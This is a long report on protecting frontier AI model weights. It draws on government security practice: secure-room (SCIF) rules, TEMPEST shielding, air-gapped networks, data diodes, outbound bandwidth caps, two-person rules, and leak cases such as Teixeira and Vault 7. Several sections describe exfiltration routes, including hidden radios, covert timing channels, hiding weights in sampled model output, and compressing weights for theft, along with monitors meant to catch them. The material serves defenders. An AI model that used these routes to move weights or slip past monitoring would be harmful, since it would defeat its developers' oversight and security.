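Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Starting in 2022, he posted secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in chat groups on Discord, a service popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

In 2018, three years before he got his clearance, his high school suspended him over remarks about guns and firebombs, and the local police refused him a firearms license because of it. The incident would have justified closer supervision, though it did not prove that he would leak anything.

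Teixeira's unit failed most clearly at supervising him. Colleagues saw him take notes on intelligence and put one in his pocket. Supervisors told him to stop taking notes, and later to stop searching for material unrelated to his work, but he kept his access. He sometimes worked night shifts with nobody watching him. In December 2023 the Air Force's inspector general reported that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. Full reports could have ended the leaks months earlier.

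His unit's leaders had also blurred the need-to-know rule by giving computer staff intelligence briefings, which were meant to show them why their work mattered. Feynman had done much the same for his soldiers at Los Alamos, with excellent results. But the inspector general found that the unit had shared more secrets than this purpose required, and that the briefings made it harder to question why a technician was reading intelligence.

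The Air Force disciplined 15 people and temporarily removed the unit's intelligence mission. A Pentagon review told commanders to recheck who needed access to secret material, called for better detection of phones and other devices in secure rooms, and recommended a central office for insider threats and monitoring. These measures mostly concern supervision and access rather than background checks.

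Snowden and Teixeira are only two of several million people who have held clearances, and nobody can count the leaks that vetting prevented by keeping someone out. But both looked after computers, and that work gave them far more access than their rank would suggest. Administrators of a lab's storage systems and training clusters, including those who work for an outside cloud provider, are in a similar position, and a lab would miss them if it reserved its strictest vetting for well-known researchers.

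## Secure-room standards applied to AI data centers

Vetting administrators does little good if an outsider can walk into the data hall or pick up its signals from across the street. The government's strictest building rules address both dangers. They apply to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where people handle the most tightly held intelligence. *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes SCIFs as rooms, vaults or entire buildings, so a data center could be one. But most SCIFs look like ordinary offices, and a large AI campus has thousands of times the floor area of a conference room.

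### What Intelligence Community Directive 705 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for SCIFs in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The directive is only a few pages long, and its central rule is that a government official must accredit a SCIF before anyone uses it. The head of an intelligence agency makes that decision or delegates it to one named official. If the room falls short of the standard, a different official must decide whether to grant a waiver.

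The construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). For an ordinary SCIF in the United States, the main requirements are:

- **Perimeter.** The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous six-sided shell, including above the ceiling tiles and below any raised floor.
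- **Sound.** At Sound Group 3, the usual minimum, someone outside cannot make out loud speech. Rooms with loudspeakers need the stricter Group 4.
- **Penetrations.** Builders seal the gap around every pipe and cable. Steel bars block air ducts with an opening larger than 96 square inches, so that nobody can crawl through.
- **Alarms.** Sensors cover the doors and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if staff lock the material in safes, or 5 minutes if they leave it out. A guarded outer perimeter can extend the 5 minutes to 15.
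- **Devices.** Phones, smart watches and other wireless devices stay outside unless an official approves an exception.

Nobody can lock a running accelerator in a safe overnight, so a data hall would have to meet the rules for material left out.

Builders are supposed to consult the accrediting official before designing anything or ordering materials. The Center also warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as built to SCIF standards may not qualify. The official can accept a nonstandard method if it protects the room equally well. This would be useful in a data center, where many of the standard details do not fit.

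A lab could follow all of these standards, but it could not get a building accredited just to hold its own weights, because the directive covers only facilities for intelligence information.

### The 2025 revision

In January 2025, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, told agencies to bring older SCIFs up to the current standard, with plans due by the end of 2025 and the work by the end of 2028. In NISPPAC (2025), the transcript of a meeting between the government and its cleared contractors, an ODNI official estimated that these older rooms made up at least half of all SCIFs. ODNI was also rewriting the standards and had drafted one for data centers. Cloud companies had told ODNI that parts of that draft would be a major challenge, and wanted more freedom to substitute other protections.

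In May 2025, ODNI described most of the documents in the rewrite as drafts. Its account is more reliable than those from the industry, where many treated the rewrite as finished. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, told landlords and contractors that the new rules required radio-frequency shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, shielded cables, and filters on power lines. They expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild.

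On May 4, 2026, the Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that the 2021 specifications remain in effect, a revision is still coming, and existing rooms may have to meet it. In July, the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) still gave 2028 as the deadline despite the withdrawal.

Radio-frequency (RF) shielding is becoming more common in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Adamo Security, a company in the SCIF business, reports that the Navy has required it in new SCIFs since July 2023. WBDG (2026), an online library of building guides, lists a new military construction specification for shielding fixed facilities, dated May 2026. The methods are fairly simple. According to DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), builders put copper or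 aluminum foil behind the drywall, cover the seams with conductive tape, and seal around every pipe. Some use thin sheet metal instead of foil.

Contractors question whether shielding secure rooms is worth the money. In NISPPAC (2026), the transcript of the committee's next public meeting, their representative complained that a draft risk assessment tool seemed to rate everything as high risk. He suspected that a security chief with an extra million dollars would spend it first on insider threats, cyber defense or the supply chain. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications, argues that a uniform checklist can overprotect some facilities and underprotect others. Contractors have an interest in cheaper rooms, but an AI lab should ask the same question about its own shielding.

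### How equipment leaks information

TEMPEST is the government's name for both unintended signals from electronic equipment and the measures against them. Whenever the current in a wire changes, the wire gives off a weak radio wave. A computer's currents change with the data it processes, so the waves carry traces of that data. Some of the signal also travels out along power cables, telephone lines and metal pipes.

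The American military learned during the Second World War that cipher machines could leak secret text through stray electrical signals. A declassified NSA history describes how engineers at Bell Labs noticed that a distant oscilloscope jumped every time a cipher machine stepped. Army officers doubted that this mattered, so the engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from a code center in New York and recorded the center's signals for an hour. Within a few hours they had recovered about 75 percent of the secret text.

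A terabyte of model weights is a much bigger target than a telegram. Suppose an eavesdropper could extract 1,000 useful bits per second from a cluster's radio noise:

1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits  
8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 8,000,000,000 seconds, or about 250 years

An encryption key is only about 256 bits long, so capturing it at the same rate would take a quarter of a second. A real attack would be slower, since the attacker has to average many noisy measurements, but it could still be practical. If the key protects stored checkpoints, a thief who has also copied the encrypted files can read them.

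A model's structure can leak too. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University held a probe against one of Google's small AI chips and worked out the layers of the model running on it with more than 99 percent accuracy. They needed to touch the chip and did not recover the weights, but a lab may also want to keep its model's structure secret.

A hidden transmitter is a more serious danger to the weights themselves. If someone plants a small radio in a server, and it can send 100 million bits per second, the whole terabyte could be gone in:

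8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

Shielding weakens both accidental leaks and signals from hidden radios. Every 10 decibels (dB) of shielding cuts a signal's power to a tenth. NSA 94-106, the government's specification for heavily shielded enclosures, requires 100 dB over most of its frequency range, which lets through one ten-billionth of the power. A lighter shield of 40 dB lets through one ten-thousandth. That would probably be enough for accidental leaks in most places, but it would reduce the signal from a one-watt transmitter only to a tenth of a milliwatt, which a good antenna nearby might still pick up.

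Distance helps as well. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. Compare an eavesdropper 3 meters away, on the other side of an office wall, with one 300 meters away, outside a fence:

300 ÷ 3 = 100 times as far  
100 × 100 = 10,000 times weaker, or 40 dB

A wide, guarded perimeter gives a campus some of the protection that a downtown office has to build, because it keeps outside receivers at a distance. It does not protect against a receiver that an insider has hidden within the fence.

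Filters on the power lines let ordinary 60-hertz electricity through and block the higher-frequency signals that carry data. They cannot hide slow changes in how much power a campus draws, so anyone who can monitor the total can probably tell when a training run starts and stops, though not what the model has learned.

*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that a government specialist, called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, evaluates each SCIF and advises on shielding according to the risk, so these choices are not left to the builder. Agencies differ in how they check the result. According to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the CIA told contractors in 2025 that it accredits rooms without TEMPEST testing if they meet its construction standards. A lab could hire a former government specialist, but that person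 would not have access to current intelligence about foreign eavesdroppers' capabilities.

### Red Zones and Black Zones

The SL5 Standard, the draft overlay for AI facilities, adapts these rules for private companies. Its construction chapter, *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, replaces classified information with protected models and secrets, and security clearances with the lab's own SenL-5 vetting level. The company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official.

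A Red Zone is a space built to the ICD 705 standard. Every system with network access to the protected secrets must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to those secrets, though it can be in the same building. The Red Zone requirement covers researchers' desks as well as data halls, so a lab that wants its San Francisco staff to use the isolated network needs a Red Zone in its office there.

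Red Zones have no windows except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and have shielding. The draft bans wireless devices, so all equipment uses cables. The power supply needs its own conditioning so that the power line doesn't leak information about the computations. According to the draft's *Security Architecture Overview*, each entrance has a double-door vestibule to prevent people from following others in.

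Weight Enclaves also keep their computers in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. Their traffic travels through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted.

Most of this is sensible, but the sound rule seems misplaced in a data hall. The draft requires Sound Group 3 or 4 around every Red Zone, but few people discuss secrets next to thousands of loud fans. Sound can also reveal what a machine is doing. In 2013, Israeli researchers extracted an encryption key from the noise of a laptop, but that was one machine in much quieter conditions. A lab would do better to spend its soundproofing budget on offices and control rooms.

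Since January 2026, according to ISOO, the government has let contractors approve their own open storage areas, which hold less sensitive classified material, if they follow DCSA's procedures. A lab that accredits its own Red Zones could at least copy ICD 705's waiver rule and have a second person decide on exceptions.

The SL5 Task Force leaves several expensive questions open:

- whether shielded racks need the full NSA 94-106 specification or a reduced one;
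- which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should count as, which depends largely on how close an eavesdropper could get;
- whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building;
- how to isolate Red Zones that share power, cooling or fire suppression;
- whether a company's certification of its own facility provides meaningful assurance.

The draft also does not settle which parts of ICD 705 apply. A lab that wants only to prevent the theft of weights and keys would need fewer parts than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or the theft of its methods.

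### The size of an AI campus

The campus that the developer Crusoe has been building for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, shows how large AI data centers can be. Crusoe announced in March 2025 that the campus would have eight buildings, about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power. Each building could hold up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators.

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average cost of a SCIF between $350 and $1,000 per square foot. A 2,000-square-foot office SCIF would therefore cost $700,000 to $2 million. At the same rates, the whole Abilene campus would come to:

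4,000,000 × $350 = $1.4 billion  
4,000,000 × $1,000 = $4 billion

This is a rough guide at best. The figures include ordinary construction that a data center needs anyway, but they come from much smaller projects, and heavy shielding could cost more. Investors put about $15 billion into the Abilene buildings, and the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips for them. Even the higher estimate would add only about 7 percent to their combined total, so a frontier developer could probably afford it.

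Cooling is a harder problem, because the openings that let heat out can also let radio waves out. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the NSA 94-106 range, a radio wave is 3 centimeters long and can pass through a hole wider than about 1.5 centimeters. Builders therefore cover air vents with a metal honeycomb of narrow tubes, which also restricts airflow.

A rack of 72 GB200 accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through, carrying away that heat takes about:

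Air: 10 cubic meters per second  
Water: 3 liters per second

A honeycomb vent on a single rack could not comfortably pass enough air to cool the hardware inside. Water cooling needs only a pair of pipes, which a builder can bond to the metal shield. The newest racks already send most of their heat into liquid because air could not cool them, so they are easier to shield than the air-cooled servers they replaced.

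Staffing is the other difficulty, because a campus of this size needs several thousand construction workers at its peak. SCIF builders in the United States can employ only citizens and permanent residents, and contractors at the March 2026 meeting recalled that ODNI had considered allowing only citizens. Either rule would shrink the pool of electricians and pipefitters, who are already scarce. A lab could limit the rule to workers who install the perimeter, the alarms and the network cables, but someone would have to watch the other workers.

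Technicians keep coming after the building opens. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators in 2024, faults in the accelerators or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a building with 50,000 accelerators would have:

220 ÷ 54 = about 4 faults a day  
4 × (50,000 ÷ 16,384) = about 12 faults a day

That is about 100 a day for the whole campus. Some faults clear with a restart, and failure rates vary with the hardware, but the lab would still need repair staff every day, with escorts for anyone below SenL-5. This is manageable with permanent staff, but admitting whichever technician the supplier had available would be much riskier.

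Broken parts also have to leave the facility, and solid-state drives, unlike an accelerator's main memory, keep their contents without power. Contractors complained at the May 2025 meeting that they had no approved way to clean these drives after a spill of classified data, which can cost them millions of dollars. A lab can afford to shred its drives and should shred any that have held weights.

### Shielding the building, the room or the rack

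One Abilene building has about 500,000 square feet of floor. If it were a single story, shielding the floor and roof alone would take 1 million square feet of metal. A rack's outer surface is only about 100 square feet:

50,000 accelerators ÷ 72 per rack = about 694 racks  
694 × 100 square feet = 69,400 square feet

So shielding the racks takes roughly a fourteenth as much metal, not counting racks for storage and network switches. But it requires 694 enclosures, each with its own door, pipes, power filters and network connections.

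| What the lab shields | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Standard racks fit inside; the shield also covers radios hidden outside the racks | A bad seam or an open loading door weakens protection for everything inside; very hard to add later |
| Room | Standard racks still fit; a fault in one hall does not expose the others | Every pipe and cable into the hall needs treatment; adding a shield later means closing the hall |
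| Rack | Works in an existing building; the lab can add enclosures gradually | Technicians open and close hundreds of doors, and the seals wear; a new generation of racks may need new enclosures |

Shielding individual racks looks like the obvious choice for a small system, such as a few dozen machines that hold encryption keys or serve an unreleased model. It is less attractive for a training cluster, where nearly every rack holds part of the weights and so belongs to the Weight Enclave. Shielding the whole hall may be simpler there. Shielding an entire building seems hard to justify unless the site is so cramped that an eavesdropper could park beside the wall.

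Rack design also changes quickly. Nvidia has announced future racks that would draw about 600 kilowatts, five times as much as current racks. A shielded hall could hold several generations of equipment if it had enough power and cooling, but an enclosure built around today's rack might be obsolete in three years.

### Oak Ridge and the time it takes

The government builds computing centers to ICD 705. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is planning one for classified work, and the design must adhere strictly to the standard. The lab's fact sheet, *Government Computing Facility*, describes a building of about 329,000 square feet with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling.

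The data center has two separate data halls on its upper floor, mechanical and electrical equipment below them, and a connected three-story section where staff work. This layout would suit an AI lab, which could use it to keep the mechanics who service its pumps out of the halls that hold its weights. The laboratory also plans for new generations of hardware.

Oak Ridge's project suggests that a secure computing center of up to 100 megawatts is feasible, but the Abilene campus is about twelve times as big:

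1,200 megawatts ÷ 100 megawatts = 12  
4,000,000 square feet ÷ 329,000 square feet = about 12

A lab might build a campus of a dozen such centers, each with its own perimeter. It could also put one center on an ordinary campus and keep its most sensitive models there, though a frontier training run may need more than 100 megawatts.

The fact sheet gives no completion date, but an earlier project offers some guide. The NSA began building a 65-megawatt data center in Utah in January 2011 and planned to finish in 2013. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that electrical failures had destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by a year. The power system caused the delay, not the security rules, so a commercial builder with more experience of large electrical loads might have done better.

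Cushman & Wakefield estimates that even a normal SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit. Contractors told the government in March 2026 that accreditation alone was taking 12 to 18 months. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports that, because of the delays, the Defense Department now plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs for companies that lack one. Lab staff could read classified threat reports in these mobile rooms, but the rooms can't replace a secure data hall.

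Commercial builders work much faster. Crusoe broke ground in Abilene in June 2024 and planned to have power in the first two buildings within about a year. A lab that accredits its own Red Zones would not have to wait for government accreditation, but it would still have to plan the shielding, filters and pipe fittings before construction starts. Contractors who now have to add shielding to finished SCIFs are tearing out walls, and many have nowhere else to work in the meantime. A lab that had to add shielding later would face the same disruption in a hall full of accelerators, possibly during a training run.

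## Isolated networks and limits on outbound data

A terabyte of weights can leave a shielded hall much faster through its cables than through radio noise. The government protects its classified networks by keeping outside connections to a minimum and controlling each one. A lab can copy most of these methods. It can also limit how fast data leaves, which works unusually well for weights because the file is so large.

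### How classified networks stay separate

The basic measure is an air gap, meaning that no cable or wireless link joins the protected network to a less trusted one. The military's Secret network, which IL6 cloud services use, is separate from the internet in this sense, although its encrypted traffic can cross shared long-distance cables.

People on a secret network still need outside data, such as weather reports and software updates. A data diode lets this data in without letting anything out. In a common design, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has only a light sensor, and one optical fiber joins them. No software fault can make the sensor emit light. Because the receiver can't send anything back, it can't confirm that a file arrived, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once. A diode that points inward protects secrecy, but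 it does not stop a malicious file from coming in.

Sending information from a secret network to a less secret one requires judging its content. A guard is a device that opens each message at the boundary, checks it against rules on format, labels and content, and rejects whatever fails, though it may pass doubtful cases to a person. NIST warns, in a discussion that Thiergart and colleagues reprint in the SL5 Standard, that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities. Guards work best on rigid formats, such as an aircraft's position, which is a few numbers that a guard can check completely. They work less well on the output of language models, which is mostly prose, because prose can hide a message in its choice of words.

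When two secure sites are linked, a device at each end encrypts all traffic between them. The NSA certifies "Type 1" encryptors for classified traffic, and one of its programs allows two layers of commercial encryption instead.

Removable media can bypass network isolation and limits on outbound data. In 2008 a worm got into the U.S. military's classified networks, apparently from an infected flash drive, and the Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of secret documents onto rewritable discs. The Defense Department then disabled writing to removable media on most of its Secret-level computers.

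### The SL5 Standard's network

The SL5 Standard places one isolated network inside another:

| Zone | What it holds | What may run there | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data arriving from outside | Automated screening, with human review of flagged items | Only screened data moves inward |
| SL5 Network | Researchers' computers, experiments and lower-risk models | Approved software; unreviewed code only in confined environments | None to outside networks; encrypted links between sites |
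| Weight Enclave | Protected weights and every system that uses them directly | Only tested and signed code | A capped outbound link to the SL5 Network; no direct link to another enclave |

Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside an enclave, the rule that would change researchers' work the most. Today an engineer studying a model's internals can edit a few lines of code and rerun them at once. Under this rule, the engineer would have to submit the script for testing and signing, then wait for the results to come out over a slow link. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves would stay in the wider SL5 Network, without direct access to the weights.

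Even if all code is signed, an intruder who controls the host computer might leak data by chaining together approved operations that are each harmless alone. The draft acknowledges that current accelerators lack a defense against this, and suggests having the chip accept operations only in an approved order or merging them into larger units that engineers have checked as a whole.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Each must meet Level 3 of the federal standard for cryptographic devices. According to the draft, Type 1 devices may be preferable, but a lab would need the government's cooperation to get them. The encryptors are meant to cut the connection if one breaks, and the Task Force has not settled how to provide backups.

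Encryption protects the link against someone who taps the fiber, but not against an intruder inside the enclave who sends the weights out disguised as ordinary traffic. The cap on outbound data is meant to stop that kind of theft.

### The arithmetic of a cap

A cap is a hardware limit on how many bits per second can leave. The simplest version is a connection whose electronics cannot go any faster, whatever the software tells them. For a one-terabyte model:

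1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits  
8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

| Outbound cap | Time to move 1 terabyte | Time if the thief shrinks the file to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

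The cap does not have to recognize a theft in order to slow it, which is a great advantage over most monitoring.

The last column matters because a thief can accept a slightly worse model in exchange for a smaller file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that weights can be compressed further for theft than for normal use. A lab should therefore calculate its cap from the smallest file that would still be worth stealing.

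Stealing part of a model is usually much less useful, since each answer depends on every layer. But a thief who already has an earlier version may need only the changes. A thief can also take different parts from different places. If 100 enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap of 1 megabit per second, the combined theft takes:

93 days ÷ 100 = about 22 hours

The lab therefore has to limit total outbound data across all its copies and cover every route data could take out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists the main network, the management networks that administrators use to control servers, and covert channels. A covert channel might encode bits in the delays between packets, which a cap on ordinary data would not count. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would erase signals hidden in timing and in packet headers. The gateway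 is meant to let an outside party verify what a cluster is computing, but a lab could also use it to prevent theft.

A cap only delays theft, so its value depends on whether anyone notices the theft in time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before people can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team might catch, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. Ninety-three days is probably enough for a competent team to notice something. But the SL5 threat model assumes an attacker who works for years, and in one undisturbed year at 1 megabit per second, that attacker could move nearly four terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure for the cap, and say it should depend on the model's size and the threat.

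A cap on outbound data is almost useless for protecting small secrets. A one-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross the 1-megabit-per-second link in 8 milliseconds. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such insights are also spread across code, documents and people, so no single boundary contains them.

### Serving users through a narrow link

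A cap must also leave room for legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the data that must leave the enclave, and call for other controls where this is false. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or sending only a plan for a weaker model to carry out.

The proposed isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not run its public chatbot there. It is designed mainly for a lab close to automating its own research, which would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access. A lab that depends on customers would have to sell a less sensitive model or give up the air gap.

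Without an air gap, a cap on outbound data must still leave room for the model's normal output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers handle 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day. If all of that traffic is output, the cap must be at least 93 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole channel could copy the model out in a day.

Compressing the output would allow a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, studied how far this can go. In their main lossless method, the sender and receiver both run a small language model that predicts the next word. Words that the model expects take very few bits to send. Applying their compression ratios to the same 1,000 gigabytes gives:

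| How the lab compresses its output | Data per day | Cap needed | Time to steal 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000 GB | 93 megabits per second | 1 day |
| Ordinary file compression | 330 GB | 31 megabits per second | 3 days |
| Prediction by a language model | 100 GB | 9.3 megabits per second | 10 days |
| A shorter rewrite, then prediction | 30 GB | 2.8 megabits per second | 33 days |

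These figures are favorable because they assume that all the output is text and compresses as well as the text in the tests. The lab would also need accelerators outside the boundary to decompress the output, and users might not like shorter answers. But the basic approach is sound because text compresses better than weights, so compression helps the lab more than the thief.

A more extreme method keeps the large model inside the isolated network and lets it answer only yes-or-no questions from a small model outside. With ten answers (ten bits), the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the easier benchmark problems that it had failed but a larger model could solve. On harder benchmarks, it solved 7 to 38 percent of such problems. Much of the gain came from giving the small model another chance to work on the problems. On grade-school math, it recovered 23 percent with the large model's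 help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did better when it answered its own questions. The method is therefore far from replacing a direct connection to the large model.

A thief could also hide weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Language models choose each word partly at random, and an intruder who controls the server can make those choices carry a message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a separate machine that repeats the computation with the same random seed and checks whether each word is one the model could plausibly have produced. Small numerical differences between machines leave some slack, which the thief can still use. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the channel for hidden data:

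1 day ÷ 0.005 = 200 days

This would be a large improvement for a modest amount of extra computing. However, the tests used models much smaller than today's frontier systems, and the checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab must also protect. Rinberg and colleagues note that Anthropic already limits outbound data, so at least one frontier lab considers some form of cap practical.

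### RAND's secure inference data centers

A lab can isolate a model much more strictly in a facility that does no training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design relies on partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols.

The partitions divide the facility so that breaking into one part does not expose the rest. For example, the computer that receives a user's question does not need to hold the weights. Diodes let data move in only one direction. Because a user has to send a question and get an answer, the facility needs a one-way path in and a separate one-way path out. An intruder who seized the receiving computer could not pull the weights back through the inbound path and would have to reach the outbound one.

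Formally verified protocols control what crosses between partitions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has some property for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Engineers might prove, for instance, that only messages of a fixed format and length can leave. The proof depends on its assumptions, and a chip altered in the factory may violate them. A proof about format also would not rule out data hidden in the wording of a valid answer.

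RAND describes the method as running from concept to circuit. Designers start with what the facility must protect, work down to individual components, and leave out any feature the job doesn't require. In March, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young presented similar design choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Their data center has fixed software, no networking, few physical inputs and hardly any staff on site, and its users must tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young think adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". If they are right, most of the government regimes that labs might borrow have the same weakness, because those regimes consist largely of such controls.

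RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. A military command might run the same model for a year, but a commercial lab that changes its software every week could not work this way.

RAND also says that builders could start today with proven technologies. That is more optimistic than the SL5 Standard, which lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. RAND recommends detailed designs and prototypes as the next step, so the cost and speed of a working facility are still unknown. The facility, like a cloud authorization, would protect only the copy of the weights inside it.

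### Training across several sites

Isolation costs the most when one training run spans several data centers. In a common arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the sites exchange gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments with one number for each weight. For a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, one step every ten seconds would require:

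1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes per exchange  
2 terabytes every 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

Engineers can reduce this traffic considerably, but the security problem remains because gradients are about as large as the weights. A link that could carry the traffic could also send out a one-terabyte model in five seconds. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a single gradient exchange would take about 185 days.

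Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each Weight Enclave in one facility and require encrypted physical media for any transfer over the cap. This works well for delivering a finished model, since a courier can carry a terabyte on one drive, but they concede that it may be infeasible for training. They suggest one speculative alternative, in which several sites train by reinforcement learning (letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding success) and exchange gradients by courier once a day.

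At ten seconds a step, each site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that matched ordinary training on a small language model while its machines communicated only once every 500 steps. A daily courier would stretch that interval about 17 times:

8,640 ÷ 500 = about 17

The copies might diverge too much for their adjustments to combine usefully. Reinforcement learning may tolerate longer gaps because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, but nobody has shown that a frontier run can work this way.

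Companies have been moving away from isolated sites and toward training models across linked data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, which were kept synchronized throughout. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centers in Georgia and Wisconsin over a dedicated network so that they could work on the same training job. One reason is that several large supplies of electricity are easier to find than one enormous one.

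A lab could avoid the need for fast long-distance links by training on a single campus. At its announced maximum, the Abilene campus would hold 400,000 accelerators, enough for a very large run if all eight buildings counted as one facility. The Task Force is also asking whether several encryptors in series could make a fast long-distance link safe enough. They might stop an eavesdropper from reading the traffic, but the link would still have enough bandwidth for an intruder at either end to send out the whole model.

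Sites that only serve the model don't need to exchange gradients, so couriered copies would be enough. But *CloakLM* (2026) points out that commercial inference runs on rented accelerators and in shared data centers in many places. Each site would need its own Weight Enclave, and many owners would not or could not build one.

### The CIA's Vault 7 loss

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The documents came from DevLAN, a software development network separate from the agency's main one. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted copy after prosecutors mentioned the report in a criminal case, according to The Washington Times (2020). A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft in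 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

The task force estimated that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016. The range is so wide because the network kept too few records for investigators to determine how much was taken. A one-terabyte model falls well within that range.

DevLAN was certified and accredited and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. Yet it had no monitoring of users' activity, no thorough server logs and no effective controls on removable media. Users shared administrator passwords and could reach old data indefinitely, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The agency had better safeguards on its main network but had been slow to extend them to specialized systems like this one, partly because the teams running them wanted to work quickly. An AI lab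 could easily make the same exception for its research cluster.

The agency learned of the theft about a year later, and only because WikiLeaks announced it. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known. This is a serious warning for any lab that relies on a cap to give it time, because a 93-day delay would not have helped an organization that noticed nothing for a year.

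The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the several-terabyte folder that held the finished versions of the tools. The folder's size "made it harder to export", which supports using size to protect large files. But the folder was also better protected, so size may not have been the main obstacle to taking it.

Vault 7 also shows a weakness in the SL5 design. Network isolation does little against an insider who can copy files to a drive and carry it out, and the SL5 Standard relies on such drives for large transfers between enclaves. At 100 megabytes per second, a modest speed for a modern drive, copying a one-terabyte model takes less than three hours. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless if only the destination enclave has the key. But an administrator who can choose the key when writing the drive could encrypt it so that it can be decrypted somewhere else.

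## Two-person rules and nuclear custody

The government usually guards against a dishonest administrator by requiring a second person. It applies this rule most strictly to cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons, which it also protects with locks, seals, receipts and regular counts.

### What the second person must be able to do

The Committee on National Security Systems defines two-person integrity as a way of storing and handling certain cryptographic keys so that nobody has access to them alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. A guard who watches an administrator type but doesn't understand the commands would not meet this requirement.

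The nuclear two-person rule has the same basic requirement but stricter qualifications for the pair. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), both team members must be in the Personnel Reliability Program, have completed nuclear safety training, and know the safety requirements of their task. Two people who have only interim certification can't form a team.

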